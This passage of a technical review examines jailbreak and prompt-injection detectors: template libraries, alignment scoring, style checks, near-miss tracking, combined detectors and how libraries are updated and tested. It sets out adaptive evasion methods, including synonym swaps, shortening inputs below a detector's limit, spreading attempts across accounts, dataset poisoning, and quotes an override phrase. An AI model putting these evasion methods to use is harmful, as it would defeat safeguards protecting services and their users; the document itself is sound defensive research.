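The model assumes that the real patterns never change, so the learner eventually finds them. This assumption is likely to make the defender's task easier in the model than it is with prompts. In the slides for their talk, Venkataraman and colleagues note that a learner may never settle on the right answer if the attacker can change the signature. A worm often needs particular bytes to exploit a flaw in a program, but an attacker may be able to replace every word in a jailbreak template.

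The result is in one respect less alarming than it sounds, because doubling the number of candidates for each pattern adds only *n* mistakes to the first row, or four in the example. A service could correct its library quickly if it learned about every missed attack, but it may never find out that a prompt got through.

The attacker also has less power when an attack looks very different from normal traffic. Venkataraman and colleagues measure this with an overlap ratio *d*, the largest share of the real patterns that occur together in normal messages. If the learner only has to be right about attacks and about messages that people normally send, the bound for one common class of learners falls to

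log *r* / log(1/*d*)

In the example, if normal messages never contain more than half of the patterns together, the bound is 4 instead of 16. Libraries of long templates benefit most because they contain many sentences that ordinary users would never combine. Short override phrases gain much less because their words often appear together in harmless prompts.

### How many disguises are there?

*On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) tried to measure how much an attacker can vary shellcode, which is machine code slipped into a running program. Polymorphic shellcode is usually encrypted and preceded by a short decoder that restores it. Encryption changes everything except the decoder from copy to copy, so the attacker has to vary only the decoder, which is typically 30 to 50 bytes long.

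Song and colleagues first put the same shellcode through each of six existing disguising tools 10,000 times. Some tools produced very little variety. Scores for variety ranged from 0.07 to 0.91, on a scale where random bytes score 1. Every decoder from a tool called CLET contained the same nine-byte string, so a scanner could use that string as a signature, although the decoders didn't need those particular bytes to work.

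They then used a program to search for ten-byte sequences that modify the code around them, as a decoder has to. The program changed and recombined sequences that worked, and kept the new ones that also worked. After several weeks it had found about two million different sequences, with no sign that it was running out. The bytes in these sequences were spread almost evenly over all possible values, so they showed no obvious statistical pattern.

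The two million sequences are strong evidence of variety, but they don't prove that detection is impossible. They are a tiny fraction of the 2⁸⁰ possible ten-byte strings, and a ten-byte sequence is simpler than a full decoder. Song and colleagues say only that the problem is "likely intractable by known methods".

A large number of variants doesn't by itself defeat alignment either. If ten words in a template each have five listed options, including the original, the template has 9,765,625 versions. A list of exact strings would need an entry for each version, but d028 needs only one template and ten synonym groups. Song and colleagues studied exact strings and byte statistics, not methods that score each position separately.

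Prompts may also have fewer working disguises than machine code. Equivalent instructions produce the same result on a processor, however strange they look, but a language model may respond differently to two sentences with the same meaning. Neither Song and colleagues nor Munirathinam measured how many rewordings of an attack prompt still work.

Their finding about CLET is the most useful for detecting jailbreak prompts, because it shows that a detector can do well simply because attackers haven't yet tried to vary their work. Many of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected in 2023 were worded similarly, perhaps only because copying was easy and still worked.

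Song and colleagues recommend modelling normal content instead of attacks and sending anything unusual for closer inspection. They argue that a single site's normal traffic is regular and well defined. This approach could suit an assistant that answers questions about train times, but it would be harder to apply to a general chatbot, whose users may legitimately write about anything.

### Filler that fools a virus model

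Wong and Stamp (2006), in *Hunting for metamorphic engines*, tested hidden Markov models against another adaptive attack, viruses that rewrite their own code. The models detected the viruses in the test set with extremely high accuracy, while popular commercial scanners missed the most varied ones.

Lin (2009), in *Hunting for Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses*, then built a virus generator designed to evade such models, and they could not detect its output. The generator disguised the viruses with carefully chosen dead code, which is code that has no effect on what the virus does.

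Lin's padding result applies only partly to prompt detectors. The target was an ordinary hidden Markov model (HMM), which has no fixed positions to match, so enough harmless-looking code can make it score the whole file as normal. Whole-prompt embeddings and whole-text edit distance share this weakness most directly, while local alignment and profile HMMs should resist padding better.

Dead code also makes a virus larger without changing what it does. But a language model processes every word of its prompt, including the filler, so padding might change its answer.

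### Do the edits weaken the attack?

Defenders can argue that the edits needed to escape detection will often spoil the attack. The best evidence is Shen and colleagues' experiment with templates that OpenAI's apparent safeguard had made less effective on GPT-3.5. The most successful edits restored the average template to a little over half its original success rate. The edits may have weakened the templates, but the safeguard may also have still recognised some of them, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

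An attacker needs only one working template, so the average matters less to them than to a researcher. The best edited template still succeeded 86% of the time. These figures come from an old model, and newer models may be harder to attack with clumsy text.

This also seems to take little effort. In the same study, ChatGPT rephrased nearly every jailbreak it was given, and scoring both sets of commands in Munirathinam's test took less than a second on an ordinary computer. The remaining work is testing each new version on the target model. If that model is available only through a commercial service, the company may notice the attempts.

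### Keeping the library secret

An operator can also keep the template library, synonym table and threshold private. Song and colleagues similarly recommend keeping models of normal traffic private, since an attacker who doesn't know the model has to guess what to imitate. In a preprint, Munirathinam assumes that attackers have the source code, the thresholds and the published test results, but not the records that each installation builds up from its own traffic. Munirathinam argues that techniques based on these private records are stronger than those based only on the public code.

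Keeping d028's synonym table secret would have prevented the attack that cut its detections from 19 to zero, because Munirathinam needed the table to choose the words. But secrecy wouldn't make d028 a strong detector. Most of the deepset attacks got past d028 and the older patterns together, even though their writers had presumably never seen the table. An operator with a secret table could expect results closer to those than to the 19 out of 20 that d028 caught when the commands were chosen to suit it.

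An attacker who hasn't seen the table can also succeed by guessing. Suppose the table lists half of the plausible synonyms, and the attacker replaces the first and last words of a four-word phrase. Under d028's scoring rules, the new version gets through only if both replacements are unlisted, which has a 25% chance. The chance that at least one of four independent attempts gets through is 68%.

The templates are difficult to hide because many circulate on public websites. An attacker can assume that any popular one is already in the library. Venkataraman and colleagues' bounds apply even if the attacker doesn't know how the defender has tuned the system. Keeping a detector secret also prevents outside researchers from checking it.

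### Tracking near misses

An attacker who has to guess may send a series of prompts that score just below the threshold. An optional component of prompt-shield, called a fatigue tracker, looks for this pattern. The name is an analogy with metal that breaks under repeated small loads.

The tracker counts a prompt as a near miss if its score falls in a narrow band below the threshold. For each combination of source and detector, it keeps a moving average that gives recent prompts more weight:

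*e*ₜ = *α x*ₜ + (1 − *α*) *e*ₜ₋₁

Here *x*ₜ is 1 for a near miss and 0 for any other prompt, and *α* sets how quickly old prompts lose weight in the average. After a minimum number of prompts, the tracker lowers the threshold for that source if the average rises above a trigger level, which was 0.3 in Munirathinam's test. If *α* were 0.1 and the average started at zero, four near misses in a row would raise it to 0.34. The threshold returns to normal after a period without near misses.

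In the test, ten prompts from one source each scored 0.65 against a threshold of 0.7, and the program let them all through. It then blocked an eleventh prompt from the same source that scored 0.63, so the threshold for that source must have fallen by at least 0.07. A prompt with the same score from another source still passed.

This confirms that the program follows its own rule. Munirathinam did not test the tracker on real attackers or harmless users, so its recall and false positive rate are unknown. Someone writing documentation about system prompts might produce so many near misses that the service starts blocking their ordinary questions.

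Near-miss tracking also covers only the attempts that reach the live service. If the detector is public, an attacker can test drafts on a private copy and send only the final version. Tracking therefore needs some secrecy about the detector, so that the attacker has to experiment on the live service. Even then, an attacker with many accounts could avoid detection by spreading the attempts among them, because the tracker keeps a separate average for each source.

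### Combining detectors

Munirathinam's main defense against adaptive attacks is to run several detectors that work in different ways, so an attacker has to evade all of them at once. The preprint reports a partial test of this idea with an attack on d027, the detector that flags abrupt changes in writing style.

d027 ignores texts shorter than 100 tokens because it can't measure style reliably in so few words. Munirathinam wrote 20 inputs in which about 250 tokens of harmless text surrounded a command of about 30 tokens, and d027 flagged them all. Removing the harmless text brought each input below 100 tokens, and d027 then flagged none. The result was certain in advance, because the program stops before it examines a text that short.

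The full prompt-shield package, with 34 detectors, blocked all 20 short inputs. It blocked 14 with its machine-learning classifier switched off. The table lists the detectors that responded when the full package was running.

| Detector | Short inputs flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning classifier | 20 |
| Patterns for extracting the system prompt | 8 |
| d028 (alignment) | 8 |
| Patterns for overriding instructions | 3 |
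| Patterns for leaking the prompt | 3 |

The classifier flagged every input by itself, so the perfect score doesn't depend on combining detectors. Without the classifier, the others blocked 14 inputs. This doesn't establish that patterns and alignment each contributed, though Munirathinam takes it as evidence that they did. The three pattern detectors raised 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 flags. If no two of them flagged the same input, they account for all 14 and the alignment detector, d028, added none. If their flags overlapped as much as possible, d028 added six.

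The test also contained no harmless inputs, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 20 out of 20 too. The omission matters because the classifier is the ProtectAI model that wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless NotInject sentences.

Munirathinam adapted these inputs only to d027, so they still contained override commands in wording that the other detectors could recognise. An attacker targeting the whole package would edit the inputs to evade every detector. They could combine the known ways past d027 and d028, because a short text can also avoid the words in a synonym table. The classifier would then be the main obstacle. Nasr and colleagues (October 2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they tested.

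If any one detector can block a prompt, a combination of detectors is at least as hard to evade as its strongest member. How much harder depends on whether an edit that evades one detector makes the prompt easier for another to catch. Multiplying miss rates doesn't measure this added difficulty. Two independent detectors that each miss 20% of ordinary attacks would together miss 4%, but an adaptive attacker searches for prompts in that 4% instead of choosing attacks at random.

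Munirathinam plans a larger test with 100 pairs of prompts for each of five layers of defence, including an attack that adapts to each layer in turn. To measure the value of combining the layers, the test would also need to count how often a single prompt gets past all five and still works on a model.

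## How is the library of templates kept current?

A template library is built from past attacks, so its recall depends on how quickly attackers change their templates and how soon the defender adds the new ones. The best evidence on both comes from research on trained classifiers, so applying it to similarity methods requires some inference.

### Nine months without an update

Piet and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are the simulated JailbreakChat draws described earlier, and most of the rest come from Shen and colleagues' collection. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and weren't trying to evade it.

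In one study, researchers trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks, using only the first month of data. When they left it unchanged, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They also tried self-training, in which they retrained the detector every week on all the prompts so far, using its own predictions as labels for the new ones. This method needs no human labels after the first month.

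| Share of attacks missed | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on its own labels |
|---|---|---|
| All later months, 1% false positive rate | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| All later months, 0.1% false positive rate | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Last month only, 1% false positive rate | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Last month only, 0.1% false positive rate | 5.5% | 0.3% |

The second row shows the paper's headline improvement, from 4% to 0.3%. Training on human labels for every prompt gave the same miss rates as self-training over the whole period. The figures for the unchanged detector are less precise, with a margin of two percentage points over ten runs.

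Self-training worked much less well when the detector started with one week of labelled data instead of a month. The detector could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, so the comparison uses higher rates.

| Retraining after a one-week start | Missed at 1% false positive rate | Missed at 0.3% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Weekly, own labels | 2.5% | 2.7% |
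| Monthly, own labels | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| Every two months, own labels | 3.7% | 4.5% |
| Weekly, human labels | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At the 1% rate, a detector retrained on its own labels did worse than one that was never updated. Retraining only on the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about saved computation, but even with a full month of labelled data at the start, the detector missed 2.2% of attacks at the 1% rate, slightly more than with no retraining.

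The good results may also depend on how common attacks are in the dataset, where they make up about one prompt in six. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the detector labels nearly 3,900 real attacks and about 20 of the 19,650 harmless prompts as attacks. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 attacks in a million prompts, it would label about 997 real attacks and 999 harmless prompts as attacks, so about half of its new attack examples would be wrong.

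### What slow change means for a library

After nine months, the unchanged detector still caught 94.5% of attacks at a 0.1% false positive rate. Piet and colleagues conclude that reusable jailbreaks change gradually, so new templates would often resemble older ones. But their simulation also kept old templates in circulation, because half the draws favoured templates with the most votes overall. Some attacks in the last month therefore probably used templates that the detector had seen in the first month.

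If templates change gradually, a library can keep up by storing each variant it catches. Suppose the library holds "water the green plants" and uses d028's scoring rules, and neither "ferns" nor "soak" is in the synonym table. "Water the green ferns" scores 0.75 and gets flagged. "Soak the green ferns" scores only 0.50 against the original, but 0.75 against the first variant if the library has stored it.

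Mistakes can spread in the same way. The harmless "follow the previous instructions" scores 0.75 against "ignore the previous instructions". If the program automatically adds it to the library, "follow the previous recipe" then scores 0.75 too, up from 0.50. A library updated automatically could therefore come to match more and more ordinary speech, even without an attacker.

In an experiment fairly close to an embedding detector, Piet and colleagues kept a language model fixed and trained only a small classifier on its output. At a 1% false positive rate, self-training raised the share of missed attacks from 3.6% to 4.4%, while human labels lowered it to 0.1%. This suggests that an embedding detector can keep up with new templates, but that a person should check the new examples.

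### One example, a thousand variants

A defender who has seen one new attack can also generate likely variants of it before attackers do. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six attack strategies, including role-play, ciphers and conversations that approach a forbidden topic step by step. For each strategy, they gave a language model examples of successful attacks and asked it to write 1,000 more in the same style with different harmful requests.

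The researchers then compared five ways of using the observed attacks and their variants to protect three language models. Each model already had an input guard, a separate language model that screens prompts. They tested these defences on new attacks that used the same strategies, and on altered versions of each strategy that the defences had not seen.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result |
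|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | A language model writes patterns that match the attacks but not a set of harmless prompts | Successful attacks fell more than 15-fold after one example per strategy, but altered strategies got through much more often |
| Embeddings | A simple classifier learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts | Also much weaker against altered strategies |
| Retrieved examples | The guard sees the five stored attacks most similar to the prompt | Lost less against altered strategies |
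| Retrained guard | The guard itself trains on the examples | The best result on both tests |
| Added instruction | The program appends a warning to the prompt | Gained little from extra variants |

Given one example of each attack strategy, the retrained guard reduced successful attacks by 99.6% on those strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions of them. Across both tests, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded when the guard was retrained without generated variants, compared with about 1.3% when it was retrained with the full set. The variants also roughly halved the attack success rate against defenses based on regular expressions and embeddings.

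These results support adding generated variants to a template library, but they show the limits of matching by wording. Some altered strategies used misspellings, Base64 or Morse code. Cleaning the text first might have helped the regular expressions catch them, but Peng and colleagues did not include this step in any of the five defences.

All five defences made the models refuse more harmless WildChat prompts, though Peng and colleagues consider the increase acceptable. False alarms could be more common on other traffic, because the defences had also used WildChat prompts as their harmless examples. They acknowledge that this overlap probably helped the retrained guard.

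Rapid response depends on somebody noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume in their experiment that the service can recognise harmful answers afterwards, but by then the user may already have read them. They therefore think the method is better suited to attacks that need many exchanges to cause serious harm than to attacks that need only one answer.

### From experiment to live service

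Several later systems automate more of the updating. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) introduces a detector that picks out prompts unlike its training data and learns from them. In the paper's tests, the detector needed a median of 2 update steps to reach its best detection rate on a new attack, compared with 4 for LlamaGuard trained in the same way.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used on live traffic since April 2026. When staff confirm a new threat, they give the system a description and at least 30 examples. It generates about 4,000 harmful and harmless training prompts, checks them, and retrains the company's detector. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, while the earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

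In its first two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without returning them to staff. The exception was an attack in a language the models had little training data for. These figures come from the company's own deployment, and some of the 15 threats were new harmful topics rather than new jailbreak techniques.

The company's results on role-play show why new attack examples need harmless counterparts. Before the update, the detector caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. After training on both kinds, it caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. A detector could not learn to tell the two apart from a library that stored only attacks.

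Ming and colleagues also ran the *AdaptiveGuard* detector on their three new jailbreak techniques. They let it train on all the examples their own system had generated, because it had flagged at most 60% of new threats as unusual. Its F1 was between 0.93 and 0.94, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the final Sangfor detector.

Adding an entry to a template library takes far less computation than retraining a model, so a defender could add a confirmed template the same day and use it while a classifier trains on the new examples.

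### Finding templates with no stored relative

A detector can't match a prompt to a template that resembles nothing in its library. Piet and colleagues tested their self-trained detector on prompts from GCG and AutoDAN, two programs that automatically search for text that makes a model comply. The detector caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that produced harmful answers, although it missed almost none of the ordinary jailbreaks.

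They therefore built a second system, called active monitoring, which tests what a suspected template does instead of how it is worded. It has three steps:

1. A content filter checks the answer to each prompt, and the system continues only if the answer looks harmful.
2. A language model separates the template from the payload.
3. The system inserts ten known harmful requests into the template, each from a different category of harm, and sends the results to a small test model.

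If the answers fall into at least five categories of harm, the system reports a jailbreak. Counting categories matters because the test model sometimes answers the original request instead of the new one. All ten answers may then be harmful, but they belong to one category, so the template isn't reusable.

At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. It did much better than the self-trained detector on the two automated attacks.

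| Attack | Prompts tested | Prompts with harmful answers | Share of these caught by self-trained detector | Share of these caught by active monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 14% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 10% | 51% |

Active monitoring can't block the first successful use of a template, because it acts only after a harmful answer. It also misses some very long templates, which leave its test model, Mistral 7B, too little room to respond. Mistral 7B may also comply with a template that the service's own model refuses, or the reverse.

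It is also too inaccurate to add entries to a library on its own. On a service where one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, only about 8% of the prompts it flags would be attacks. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to show human analysts possible new threats.

Another approach is to train a detector without any jailbreak templates, so that it can't depend on their wording. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alert*, trained one on harmless prompts and plainly worded harmful ones. It uses the numbers that a language model computes for each word in one of its early layers, and gives less weight to words whose numbers are unlike those of ordinary text. This reduces the influence of the template and makes the payload easier to recognise, whereas a template library is used to recognise the template itself.

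They tested it with three language models and three kinds of attack, on sets with roughly equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

| Language model | Average accuracy | Average for the next best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.4% | 55.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 90.0% | 79.5% |

The worst result was 68.4%, for Vicuna on one dataset attacked with AutoDAN. The results are also not fully independent of known jailbreaks, because Lin and colleagues chose which layer to read partly by using AutoDAN prompts, and AutoDAN is one of the three test attacks. That can't explain the whole result, since accuracy on the other two attacks was usually as high or higher.

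An accuracy of 96.3% means 3.7% of verdicts were wrong, but it doesn't show how many of those were false alarms. The detector also needs the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide.

Searching for unusual prompts requires less access. The Sangfor system embeds each prompt *x* and calculates its average distance from the ten closest training examples:

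*s*(*x*) = (1/10) Σ ( 1 − cos( *f*(*x*), *f*(*c*ᵢ) ) )

The search keeps prompts that are farther from the training examples than 99% of those examples are from one another, by the same measure. It then groups similar prompts and shows a group to staff once it has at least 30 members. Grouping is necessary because about 10,000 in every million prompts would exceed the limit even if traffic were just like the training data. The company uses this search to find new harmful topics. Ming and colleagues consider automatic discovery unreliable for new jailbreak techniques, so staff collect those from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums.

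### Deciding what to store

Public collections are a convenient source of new templates but contain many unsuitable entries. Before the sorting described earlier, Piet and colleagues removed 545 duplicates from the 3,219 supposed jailbreaks they took from Shen and colleagues' collection. They then had to remove single-purpose stories, harmful requests without a template, harmless or borderline prompts, and instructions for using a prompt. They also found 54 jailbreaks among the WildChat prompts they had planned to use as harmless examples.

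*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a detector that updates its library with much less checking. The detector searches for jailbreak datasets at an interval the operator chooses, such as a week or a month, selects some by popularity, and copies the prompts from the relevant fields. Popularity is a rough guide to quality, and waiting for a dataset to become popular delays the update. An attacker might publish a dataset of ordinary sentences labelled as jailbreaks and try to make it popular, so that the detector blocks harmless users.

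Attackers could also plant decoy phrases, like those described earlier, in the jailbreaks they send to the service. Ming and colleagues require human confirmation before each update partly to make such poisoning harder, though their main experiments do not include a poisoning attempt.

Before storing a prompt, a defender should remove its payload, or the entry may match harmless questions on the same topic. The language model that does this for active monitoring is right 95% of the time, so about one entry in 20 would still need correcting. Generated variants also need checking. In one failed example from Peng and colleagues, the variant had become a question about how to build an emergency warning device from household items.

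Exact duplicates add nothing to a nearest-neighbour search, which keeps only the closest match, but they distort a profile because a variant that a hundred people copied would count a hundred times. A library can store one copy and record how often it appears. Near-duplicates are harder to judge, since a small difference may be what lets the library match the next variant.

Each new entry also needs a test on harmless traffic, because even small false positive rates add up. Suppose a defender adds ten entries a week, and each wrongly matches one harmless prompt in 10,000. After a year, the 520 new entries would flag about 5% of harmless prompts, if their mistakes didn't overlap. The defender would have to test each entry on about 30,000 harmless prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one false match from it.

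Deleting old entries would limit this growth but could make old templates effective again. The Sangfor system instead keeps selected examples of every past threat in its training data. After six updates, its F1 score on each of six general safety tests was no more than 0.003 below its starting value.

### Testing on unseen families

A test of an updated detector can be misleading if variants of one template appear in both the training and test data. In the simulated part of the JailbreaksOverTime dataset, each template appears in about forty prompts on average. If a defender splits these prompts at random, nearly every common template ends up in both sets, and the test mostly measures whether the detector recognises templates it has already seen. Splitting by date, as Piet and colleagues did, gives a more realistic mixture of old and new templates but doesn't measure recall on the new ones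 separately.

A defender can test how well a detector catches new families of jailbreak by leaving an entire family out of training. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* does this for five broad types of jailbreak. When the data was split at random instead, its best classifier missed 1.7% of attacks on average.

| Type left out of training | Share missed |
|---|---|
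| Claiming that the model is a superior version | 0% |
| Claiming special administrator access | 0% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 4% |
| Character role-play | 4% |
| Ethical appeals | 8% |

The first three types are closely related, so leaving one out still left similar prompts in the training data. Ethical appeals had no closely related type in the training data and gave the worst result. Even 8% may be too optimistic for a truly new type. Other classifiers had assigned many of the type labels and made some mistakes, so some prompts of the left-out type may have remained in the training data.

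The researchers also enlarged their dataset by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by replacing words with synonyms. Edited copies like these should stay on the same side of the train-test split as their originals. The Sangfor team took a similar precaution by keeping the examples that started each update out of its test sets.

### Sharing updates

Defenders can find new templates sooner by sharing them, because one service may have already seen an attack that is new to another. Munirathinam's list of prompt-shield's features includes a signed feed of threat information shared between installations. To sign an update, the publisher uses a secret key to compute a code from it. Recipients check the code with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the update on the way.

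A valid signature doesn't show that the entries are correct. If the publisher mistakenly accepts a harmless phrase as a template, every subscriber receives it, so each service should still test updates on its own harmless traffic. A service that handles questions about software, for example, may have to reject phrases that cause no false alarms elsewhere. Attackers may also subscribe to an open feed and learn which of their templates defenders have found.

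Subscribers also need a way to undo a bad update. The Sangfor team trains every new version from the same original model, not from the previous version, so it can discard a failed update completely. Keeping dated copies of a template library and recording which update each entry came from gives the same protection with less work.
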